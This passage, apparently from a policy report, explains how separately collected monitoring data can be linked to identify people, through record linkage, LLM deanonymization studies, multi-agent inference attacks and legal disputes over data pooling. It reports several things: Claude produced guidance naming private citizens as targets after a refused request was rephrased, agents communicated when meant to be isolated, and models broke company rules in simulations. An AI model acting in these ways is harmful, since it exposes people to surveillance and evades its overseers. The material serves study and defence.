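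The analyst finds a phone that is usually near the laboratory during the working day and near the billing address at night, and that was used to call the DNA supplier in the week of the order. The table shows the result of multiplying the invented ratios one at a time.

| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | 0.9 | 0.002 | 450 | 0.00045 to 1 | 0.045% |
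| Home area | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 0.405 to 1 | about 29% |
| Call to the supplier in the order week | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 405 to 1 | about 99.8% |

Counting phones gives the same answer. Of the million phones, about 2,000 share her work location by coincidence, and about two of those also share her home area. Her own phone has an 81% chance of matching on both fields (0.9 × 0.9), so the odds that a phone matching on both is hers are 0.81 to 2. The call to the supplier then eliminates nearly all of the coincidental matches. Identifying one phone among a million takes about 20 bits of information, and the three fields supply 8.8, 9.8 and 10 bits.

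The third field also shows why weak evidence can be valuable. Strangers almost never call a DNA supplier in a given week, so a single call makes a poor guess nearly certain, even if nobody knows what was said. The absence of a call would only halve the odds, from about 0.4 to 0.2, because half of all customers in this example never phone the supplier.

Whether 99.8% is good enough depends on the use. If an office linked 100,000 customers at these odds, about 250 links would be wrong. Tepping proposed in 1968 that the analyst assign a loss to each kind of mistake and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. A statistician counting court cases can tolerate 250 wrong links, but an investigator about to search someone's home should set the threshold much higher.

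### When the fields are correlated

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent. Among people other than the customer, those who share her workplace must be no more likely than anyone else to share her home area or to call her supplier. This is plainly false for a biologist, because her colleagues buy from the same companies and many of them live in the same part of town.

Suppose that one in 20 of the people who work near the laboratory also live in her area, instead of one in 1,000. The ratio for the home area drops from 900 to 18, and the final odds drop from 405 to 1 to 8.1 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Suppose also that one in ten of those neighbours called the supplier that week, because they also work with DNA. The third ratio then drops from 1,000 to 5, and the final odds drop to 0.04 to 1, a probability of about 4%.

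About 2,000 phones share the work location, 100 of them also share the home area, and 10 of those 100 called the supplier. Because ten phones match all three details, the one that the software would have linked to the biologist with 99.8% confidence is probably a colleague's.

Smith and Newcombe pointed out this weakness in 1975, and statisticians have since developed models that allow for correlated fields. Binette and Steorts report that Xu and colleagues (2019) found that such models improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. This suggests that the weakness matters less for a national database with full names and dates of birth than for monitoring streams, where matching would often have to distinguish between people in the same laboratory or data centre.

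### Adding a chip-registry record

A third stream can extend the profile even if it shares no fields with the phone archive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chip registry has 10,000 entries, one of them hers, and that each gives a site address and a contact's surname. The address on the DNA order matches one entry (*m* 0.8, *u* 0.0001), which raises the odds that the entry is hers from 1:10,000 to 0.8:1. The surname also matches (*m* 0.7, *u* 0.001), which raises the odds to 560:1.

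The DNA order connects all three records. By itself, it gave the biologist's name, her addresses and the gene she was studying. The phone record shows where she sleeps and when she works late, and connects her to the neurology clinic and her brother. The registry shows that she is responsible for a server, when the server moved and perhaps which company owns it. Each successful link makes the next one easier. For example, if the registry also lists her email address, the analyst can use it to search for a fourth record.

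One wrong link makes the whole profile wrong, so if the link to the phone has only a 4% chance of being right, the profile has at most a 4% chance, however reliable the registry link is. Eight datasets make 28 pairs to link, as the Ministry of Justice (2026) points out, and each dataset may hold tens to hundreds of millions of records.

### How far places and times go

The invented example relied on a phone's usual locations, and several teams have measured how distinctive real movements are. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined the phone records of 1.5 million people. They picked random points, each a place and a time, from one person's trace and checked whether anyone else's trace contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar,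 Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021).

Purchases are nearly as distinctive. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues found in *Unique in the shopping mall* that four points singled out 90% of the 1.1 million people in three months of credit card records. Knowing the price of a purchase raised the risk of re-identification further. The share singled out varies from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen.

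The known points in these experiments came from the same dataset that was searched, so a matching trace was certain to exist. Joining two separate systems is harder, because most events in one system leave no trace in the other. Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017), in *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, studied that problem with two datasets from Singapore, each covering one week and containing no names. One held the calls and texts of 2.8 million phone users, with antenna locations, and the other held the taps of 3.3 million smart cards on buses and trains.

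The researchers counted a coincidence when a phone and a card appeared close together at nearly the same time, for instance within 500 metres and ten minutes for someone walking to a stop. If the phone and the card were ever too far apart at nearly the same moment, they ruled out the pair, because one person could not have been in both places. Each card's best candidate was the remaining phone with the most coincidences. They then estimated how often that candidate would be the right one:

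| Weeks of data | All users | Card users with 30 to 49 taps a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 37% |
| 3 | 22% | 48% |
| 4 | 26% | 55% |

Only the first row is based on observed data. Kondor and colleagues extrapolated the others, and they had no list of true owners to check any of the results against. They regard the figures as minimums because their matching rule was simple. How often each system records a person seems to be the more important factor. For two datasets with about one record an hour for each person, they estimated a success rate of 95.6% after one week.

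This suggests that the three monitoring streams differ a good deal in how easily their records could be linked by movement alone. Phone metadata is dense, but a laboratory might place only a few DNA orders a month, and a chip in a data centre hardly moves. To link DNA orders and chip records, an analyst would have to rely mainly on the shared administrative fields.

### Unique is not the same as identified

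One objection to most of these studies is that a record can be unique in a dataset without anyone knowing whose it is. Identifying the person requires a second dataset that lists them by name with the same quasi-identifiers. Even then, if the first dataset covers only part of the population, the match may be wrong because someone missing from it may have the same values.

Sweeney's work shows how the second dataset supplies the name. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The city's five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, far more than the city's 54,805 voters. In 1997 she used this kind of linkage to find the hospital records of William Weld, a former governor of the state, in data that listed no names.

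In a later test, her team looked at 1,130 volunteers who had published their genetic data through the Personal Genome Project. About 579 had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that Sweeney named 241 of them, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, if nicknames counted. The objection therefore has some force, since 42% is well below even Golle's 63%, but a group is hardly anonymous when 42% of its members can be named. In *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, the Future of Privacy Forum accepted that the result was important but argued that nobody should read it as an indictment of removing identifying details from data.

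Khaled El Emam made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that uniqueness is an artefact of small datasets. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of around 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues replied that his method assumes everyone is either unique or has exactly one double, which always gives the lowest possible estimate. They tested it on the phone records of a million people. Two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000. From that sample, his method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the actual figure was about 70%.

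Using their own model, they estimated the figure for four points at 93% in a dataset of 60 million people. Under their assumptions, they could prove a minimum of only 22% for four points and 87% for five. The true value for a whole country could therefore be well below 93%, but El Emam's 1% no longer looks credible.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, asked how likely a match is to be correct when the dataset is incomplete. Their statistical model learns how attributes occur together, then estimates the chance that a matching record belongs to a particular person. They tested it on 210 populations. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at predicting which individuals were unique. Using the model, they concluded that 15 demographic attributes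 would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Monitoring streams don't usually contain that many demographic attributes, so the figure doesn't apply to them directly. But the result undermines the defence that an incomplete dataset always leaves reasonable doubt about whether a match is correct.

People outside universities have done this too. In 2016 journalists identified German public officials in the browsing histories of more than three million Germans, which the maker of a browser extension had sold as anonymous. The histories exposed the officials' medical information and sexual preferences, according to Rocher's *Anonymization in the 21st Century* (2019).

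The objection matters much less for pooled monitoring streams than for published statistics. A hospital that releases data without names can hope that nobody has a suitable second dataset to match it with, but an office with access to DNA orders already has one, because suppliers have to verify their customers' identities.

Monitoring offices cannot easily protect people by making the data coarser, which is the usual method, because their work depends on exact details. A DNA supplier needs a specific delivery address, and a chip inspector needs to know which building to visit. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did make its data coarser when it published individual COVID-19 cases in 2020. Lee, Dupervil and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Privacy and Transforming COVID-19 Case Surveillance Datasets for Public Use*, explain that the agency replaced dates of birth with ten-year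 age groups and blanked out values until at least five records shared every combination of quasi-identifiers. To guard against the mosaic effect, staff also compared their fields with hundreds of the agency's other datasets, but they found no practical way to check every dataset that someone might link.

### False links

A false link merges the records of two people into one profile. In 2011 a car dealer in Dublin, California, told Sergio Ramirez that he could not buy a Nissan on credit because his name was on the government's "terrorist list". His name was only similar to one on the list, as the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reports. The credit agency TransUnion had compared customers with the list using only first and last names, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The resulting lawsuit covered 8,185 people, and businesses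 had received reports on 1,853 of them.

The Fellegi–Sunter ratios show why people with common names are most at risk of a false match. If one stranger in 200 shares a surname on average, *u* is 0.005, and with an *m* of 0.95, agreement on surname multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by 190. For a surname that one person in 20 has, the correct multiplier is only 19, so software that uses the average for everyone will overstate the odds tenfold for people with that name. Fellegi and Sunter allowed for this by giving each value its own *u*, so that agreement on "Xander" counts for more than agreement on "John". Even then, agreement on a common name is weak evidence. Binette and Steorts mention a medical database in which 15,980 publications had an author called "J. Lee".

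Shared addresses cause the same problem. A father and son may have the same name and live in the same house, and flatmates or colleagues may share a network connection. If a university's purchasing office places every DNA order under one employee's name, the software may attribute the research of 50 laboratories to that person. These fields are also correlated, so adding more of them raises the software's confidence score for a match without making the match more accurate.

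An obvious remedy is to insist that every field agree exactly, but this increases the opposite error, the missed link. Georgia once required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, and a typing error or a variant spelling could put a registration on hold. Any threshold trades false links against missed ones. (How mistakes of both kinds affect the search for real threats comes up later, with the costs of separation.)

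Grath-Lone, Libuy and colleagues (2021) warn in *Ethnic bias in data linkage* that both kinds of matching error can be more likely for particular ethnic groups. ADR UK's *Bias in administrative data and in linked data* attributes much of the problem to spellings and naming conventions that the systems handle badly. A system designed around a fixed first name and an inherited surname will make more mistakes with people whose names don't follow that pattern.

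The most detailed recent figures on matching errors come from Britain's Office for National Statistics, whose Demographic Index combines records from eight official sources into about 120 million identities. In *Developing Quality Methods to Identify and Measure Error in the Demographic Index*, Archer, Cleaton and colleagues (2026) used two methods to estimate that between 855,000 and 1.01 million of those identities, under 1%, contain records of more than one person. They caution that most of the assumptions behind the estimates are probably wrong.

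In a sample that the team checked by hand, 26.6% of the identities in the Asian group were false merges, compared with 8.5% in the White group. The team had deliberately chosen many difficult cases, so these percentages are far higher than in the index as a whole, where the gap between the groups might also be different. Human checking was also unreliable, since two reviewers looked at each identity independently and disagreed about 26% of them.

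Archer and colleagues also note that every record added to an identity increases the chance of a false merge. A new record can cause two separate identities to be merged if it resembles both. When they wrote, the process that builds the index could not find and undo such merges.

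## What AI changes about combining data

Record linkage compares fields, so it works only on data already sorted into fields. Much of what people reveal about themselves is in ordinary prose, such as forum posts, emails and interview notes. Until recently this gave them some protection, even from people who were allowed to read it. An analyst needed time to go through the text, and a programmer had to write a converter whenever two offices stored the same facts in different formats. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection "practical obscurity". Identifying someone was possible, but identifying many people took too much work.

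Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, largely remove the obstacles posed by different formats and free text. One model can read a spreadsheet, a chat log and a photograph and put what it finds into a single list. It can do most of the analyst's reading for a few dollars. But it cannot read a chip registry that nobody has given it access to, and it can be wrong about whom a record concerns.

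### The price of a profile

*Profiling for Pennies* measured the cost of profiling a person with an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a search engine and choose its next step. The agent starts with a person's name and main affiliation. It searches the web, discards irrelevant results, extracts facts from the remaining text and photographs, and uses those facts to write its next searches. After each round, it also looks for conclusions that no single source contains. The researchers ran it on 30 computer scientists who had consented, and gave human experts the same task.

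| Investigator | Time per person | Facts found | Facts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. It was slightly slower than the experts and made about seven mistakes per profile, but it found six times as much. Computer scientists leave an unusually large public trail, so the researchers repeated the test on 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed that 92% of the facts it reported were correct. It used one volunteer's posts about cafes and restaurants to work out a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and roughly how much money the volunteer had to spend.

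Instructing the models to refuse privacy-invading work made almost no difference. GPT-4o refused about 7% of requests at one stage, and every other refusal rate was zero. Each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise a page or compare two facts, which gives a model little reason to refuse.

### Identifying pseudonymous accounts

It is harder to identify the person behind an account with no name attached. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

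The first of those percentages is the recall, the share of people the method finds. The precision, the share of its answers that are right, was 90%. Raising either one usually lowers the other.

To test larger groups, the researchers built a four-step process. A model summarises what each account reveals, and software shortlists the accounts with the most similar summaries. A model then picks the best candidate from the shortlist, and a final step scores how likely the match is to be right. The researchers compared this process with an adaptation of the method Narayanan and Shmatikov used in 2008 to link anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews. The table shows the recall for each method when 99% of its matches had to be correct.

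| Task | Accounts to match | Candidates | Recall with LLMs | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | about 33% | close to 0% |

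The film result is low partly because the models were given only film reviews, and almost half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places.

Identifying people gets harder as the number of candidates grows, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that it would fall to about 45% with a million. They say these accounts were probably easier to identify than average, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide.

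In catastrophe monitoring, most of the people searched for would have no match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This estimate seems fragile. If the method found 9% of the matches, a million searches would produce 9 correct matches on average, so 90% precision would allow only one false match. The researchers had only about 5,000 unmatched accounts to test. Even if the method made no mistakes on any of them, the true error rate could be as high as 600 false matches per million searches (at the 95% confidence level), or more than 60 for each correct match.

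Redacting names from a document does not reliably prevent identification either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on 33 of them. It produced 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be right, though they could not fully verify them.

### Links that nobody asked for

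*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models identify people when the user isn't trying to. Each model received two tables of ten records, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person in both. The user then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Depending on the type of data, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70–80% of cases, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini in 25–50%, and GPT-5 in 0–25%.

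Adding a privacy instruction cut Claude's average identification rate from 77% to 7%, while its score for completing the task fell from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user named a target and asked for that person's record, the instruction cut the identification rate from 98% to 3%, but the task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because Claude also refused legitimate comparisons.

The tables held only ten records each, so these rates are weak evidence about a search through millions. They suggest, though, that an office could link two monitoring streams by accident. An official with access to both might ask a model to summarize the week's unusual activity and receive a summary that names a person.

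### How governments use it

The mosaic effect became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow mass domestic surveillance (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

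The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already said that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Parnell and Amodei may have been talking about different things, since Amodei's example was data that agencies can buy legally. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz took the department's side, saying that it already had enough policy on AI and that the dispute was more about personalities and politics.

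Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives better evidence of what governments do with such tools. It describes accounts that the company had banned. In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It also matches people against the national biometric registry and other state records. An official can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the developer had the warrant check removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

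The Malian platform links communications metadata to a list of names, the kind of link that made the biologist identifiable. Claude wrote the software, which would normally take a team of engineers. Other models on the agency's own computers produce the dossiers, so banning the account did not shut the platform down.

According to Anthropic, a religious-affairs intelligence unit in China once employed many teams of analysts but shrank to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The operator gave Claude material in several languages and got back dossiers in a standard Chinese template. Each covered the target's China-related activities, any scandals, and anything officials could use as leverage. The targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and private citizens.

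Anthropic can see only what people do with its own product, and some figures in its report are the operators' claims about themselves. Anthropic also reports failures by Claude. Claude refused explicit requests from Iranian security units to profile people, but it helped with much of the software they needed for profiling. In a Chinese case, it refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

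### Does AI change the scale or the kind?

The FBI and other agencies could buy and combine personal data long before these models existed, and Sweeney needed only a voter list to find a governor's hospital records. In Axios's *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. Lermen and colleagues likewise say their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice.

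Ko and colleagues' rerun of the Netflix experiment mostly supports this view. They tested how often each method could pick out one user among 1,000 from a few of that user's ratings, slightly altered. With eight ratings, the 2008 method succeeded 98% of the time and GPT-5 99%. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the older method and 53% for Claude 4.5. When data is plentiful and already organized in fields, a language model adds little accuracy, and its main advantage is that nobody has to design the matching method by hand.

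The change is mostly one of scale, but scale matters a great deal here. Human experts would need about 170 working years to profile a million people at 18 minutes each, so an agency has to choose its targets and will usually have some reason for choosing them. With AI, the same work would cost $3 million at $3 per profile, and the agency could profile everyone first and look for reasons afterwards. The unrequested links that Ko and colleagues found may be a change in kind, because older matching software linked two datasets only when someone told it to.

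### Agents that question one another

If AI agents run the separate monitoring systems, they can pool their information without anyone merging a database. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) uses 119 scenarios with invented data to measure how much a questioner can learn from agents that each hold only harmless information. In one scenario, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second holds purchase records, and the third holds insurance claims. The questioner asks each in turn, learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit but has no diagnosed heart condition, and concludes that he is privately checking for one.

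Other questions needed the same kind of combination but led to a harmless answer, which allowed the researchers to measure what each defence cost. They tested two main defences:

- **Theory of mind.** Each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to find out. It refuses if its answer would help to complete a sensitive inference.
- **Consensus.** The agents share their records of past questions and answers, then vote on each new question. One vote against is enough to block the answer.

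| Defending model | Defence | Secrets protected | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | None | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
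| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% |

"None" means that the agents reasoned step by step but had no information about which combinations were sensitive. Under that condition, the questioner obtained the secret from Qwen and Gemini about two times in three. For both models, the two percentages add up to exactly 100, as one would expect if the agents treated sensitive and harmless questions alike and the "protected" secrets were cases where the questioner failed for ordinary reasons.

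Theory of mind protected most secrets but lowered Qwen's and Gemini's scores on harmless questions by 12 or 13 percentage points, and GPT-5's by only two. Consensus did slightly better on harmless questions than no defence. Giving Qwen a list of sensitive combinations produced a higher score on harmless questions, 76.4%, but protected only 35.8% of secrets. Gemini with consensus had the best result, but it handled both the sensitive question and its harmless counterpart correctly in only 62% of pairs.

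Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for each scenario, so a real questioner might do worse. But their questioner was always Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, and a stronger model might do better against the defences.

Both defences would be awkward to use in catastrophe monitoring. They rely on a list of sensitive combinations, and when streams are run separately, usually nobody is responsible for writing one. Consensus also requires every agent to see the questions put to the others. If three monitoring agents kept a common log of all questions about the biologist's address, the log would itself be a small pooled file on her.

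### Pooling without a shared database

Suppose the DNA-screening agent can question the other two. It asks the chip-tracking agent whether there is a registered server at the delivery address, and the metadata agent whether a phone there has called a neurology clinic. Each agent answers only yes or no and shares no records. But twenty such questions could pick out one phone among a million if each one halved the remaining candidates. Restricting agents to yes-or-no answers therefore protects people only if someone also limits how many questions they can ask.

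An AI agent's queries can also reveal information. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studied research agents that use a company's private documents and search the public web. In tests of six open-source models, the agents' web searches frequently leaked private company information, and searches that revealed little separately could reveal more together. Training the agents only to do their task well made the leaks worse. Similarly, when a monitoring agent asks about an address, the recipient learns that someone there is under examination.

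Agents can also pool data through a shared memory without exchanging messages. One agent saves a note about an address, and another finds it months later while working on something else. Iran's security services already have a similar system for human staff. Anthropic describes two units that shared no code or personnel but both entered their findings in a case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman holds their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for action to take.

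The most tempting arrangement is probably a supervising model that receives reports from every monitoring agent and decides which ones deserve human attention. This gives one model access to all the streams, even if it sees only summaries. Summaries can also lose the restrictions on the original data. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a note about a bug fix in the secret "Project Titan". After two rounds of paraphrasing, the note becomes "Improved login security", which gives the next agent no sign that the information is confidential. In the same way, a DNA order that an office may use only for biosecurity could reach the supervisor as a remark that a certain customer is interested in Huntington's disease.

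Having each agent check its own conduct would not solve this. Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, tested eight models in simulated companies where each department's agent knew only its own department's facts. The models broke company-wide rules in 14% to 98% of cases. They also prove that no check confined to one department's information can reliably catch such violations, because a harmful sequence of actions and a harmless one can look identical from inside the department, as in the coin example.

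Designers could ban all communication between the agents, but they would have to verify that the ban works. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents had been communicating when they should have been isolated from one another.

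## How separately authorised data comes to be pooled, and what the law says

Data collected under separate monitoring mandates can reach the same reader in at least five ways. A president can order agencies to share it, lawmakers can create a common index across databases, an agency can reinterpret a mandate it already has, officials can buy the data, or two reporting duties can send data to the same office. The first four have already happened, and the fifth is a prediction about chip and DNA records.

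### An order from above

In *Executive Order 14243*, Trump (2025) told the heads of US agencies to eliminate "information silos" and give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, so that those officials could look for waste, fraud and abuse. The order covers merging records as well as reading them. It also calls for "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held in third-party databases. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or modify internal guidance that hindered this access.

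Nearly all of this applies only "to the maximum extent consistent with law". The order could override the agencies' own rules but not statutes, so opponents have mostly challenged particular transfers of data. The watchdog group POGO objected to the order itself, arguing that it goes against good data-security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists *California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* among the lawsuits related to *EO 14243*.

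A court has examined pooling most directly in the case of SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system that government offices originally used to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In 2025 the department added natural-born citizens, connected SAVE to Social Security records and let users search in bulk, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026) explains that the overhaul carried out an order on elections, separate from the silos order issued the same month. It is still the kind of consolidation that the silos order encourages. Democracy Docket's *In blow to Trump, federal judge blocks DHS from using citizenship database* reports that officials used the new version to check more than 67 million registered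 voters. The agencies filed the legally required privacy notice only in late October, a few days after the first court hearing.

The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and several individuals had sued on 30 September 2025, according to EPIC's *Homeland Security Citizenship Data Lawsuit*. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for them on 22 June 2026. She began her opinion in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) by noting that Congress put protections against this type of centralisation in place decades ago. She found that the agencies had no statutory authority for the overhaul and had violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. She ordered the department to restore the old system. The government can appeal, and the Justice Department promised to keep defending the use of SAVE to verify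 citizenship, according to OPB's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026).

Challengers have won several similar cases. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that stops the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing taxpayer data on a massive scale with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) (Cohn 2026, *Appeals court blocks IRS from sharing taxpayer info with ICE*). In October a federal court in New York held that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) broke the law when it gave millions of employees' records to agents of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The court will decide the remedy later (Trujillo 2026, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*). Another judge struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter rolls to compare them with immigration databases (Law360,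 *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*).

A New York judge refused to stop the US Department of Health and Human Services from sharing aid recipients' details with Homeland Security and other agencies. The nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. Irreparable harm from the mosaic effect is hard to show because it comes from an inference that nobody has drawn yet.

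### A shared identity layer

The European Union pooled its border and police data by legislation. It had built separate systems for visa applications, asylum seekers' fingerprints, border crossings, travel authorisations, foreign nationals' criminal records, and police alerts, each with its own legal basis and its own list of authorised users. Two regulations of May 2019, numbered 2019/817 and 2019/818, put a common layer on top of them. The layer has four parts:

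- A search portal sends one query to every system that the user has the right to consult.
- A biometric matching service compares fingerprints and faces across the systems.
- A common identity repository holds names, travel documents and biometric data from five of them. (The police alerts stay outside it.)
- A multiple-identity detector looks for the same person under different names, and different people under similar ones, and passes doubtful cases to an official.

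The European Commission defended the design by arguing that nobody gains new access to the underlying files. When police investigate a serious crime, for example, the repository gives them only a "hit" and the name of the system that holds a file. They must then apply for the file under that system's own rules. This is a real restriction, but even a hit can be revealing, since one in the asylum database usually means that the person sought asylum or entered Europe irregularly.

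The European Data Protection Supervisor, Giovanni Buttarelli, objected to the proposed regulations in an opinion of April 2018. He called interoperability a political choice more than a technical one and warned that it would mark a "point of no return". He was especially worried about police access to systems that governments had built for other purposes. Most people in a visa database are not suspected of anything, and he thought routine police access to their data would seriously violate purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. He also thought the proposals described the purposes of police identity checks too broadly.

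Buttarelli won some changes. The final text lets the police look for a hit only in specific cases and on reasonable grounds. But the layer itself remained, and the EU agency eu-LISA is introducing it in stages. The biometric matching service and the new register of border crossings both went live in 2025.

The difficult part of record linkage is working out which files concern the same person, and the EU's identity layer already records this. Only the access rules now keep the files separate, and a later parliament can change those rules by amending a few articles.

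### A mandate read more broadly

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expanded its use of information without a new treaty. Under its standard safeguards agreements, which date from the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors verify that none of it has gone into weapons. For two decades the inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme, sometimes in neighbouring buildings.

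The agency concluded that it had to look at each country as a whole. Under what it calls the state-level concept, analysts combine the state's declarations and the inspectors' findings with satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments. They use this combined information to plan inspections and to judge whether the declarations are complete. A machine-tool purchase, a physics paper and a new road may each mean little on their own, and the agency deliberately uses the mosaic effect of combining them to help prevent a catastrophe.

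Russia began to object publicly in 2012. Its diplomats complained that the agency's secretariat had developed the concept without approval from the member states on its board. They argued that a judgement about a whole country would be less objective than counting material at facilities, and could become political. They also distrusted tips from other governments' intelligence services, which might be false. (The case for war with Iraq in 2003 had rested partly on forged documents about uranium, and it was the IAEA that exposed the forgery.)

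The agency replied in reports to its board in 2013 and 2014. It maintained that the concept gives it no new rights and places no new obligations on states, because existing agreements already entitle it to verify that a declaration is complete as well as correct. It listed six factors it would consider for each state, including the state's nuclear fuel cycle, the type of agreement in force and the agency's past experience there, and presented them as objective. It also promised to evaluate outside information before relying on it. The board took note of the 2014 report without formally approving the concept. The agency has since written state-level plans for more than 130 countries, and Russia has continued to criticise the approach.

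The agreements cover all of a state's nuclear material, so the agency's reading of its powers is defensible, and the Iraqi case shows what went undetected under the narrow reading. But the change in practice was large, and member states learned its details mainly because Russia and others kept asking. States are unusually well placed to object because they signed the agreements and many of them sit on the board. The biologist would have no comparable way to question a DNA-screening office that read its mandate more broadly.

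### Purchase from data brokers

An agency that lacks the power to demand data can sometimes buy it. Many phone apps pass the user's location to advertising companies, labelled with an advertising identifier instead of a name. The user agreed, at most, to let a weather or prayer app know where the phone was. Brokers gather these records from many apps and sell them on.

ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service, all part of the Department of Homeland Security, bought access to such location data. In September 2023 the department's inspector general reported that all three had broken privacy rules, in particular by using the data without first completing the privacy assessments that the law requires. One border official had used it to track co-workers.

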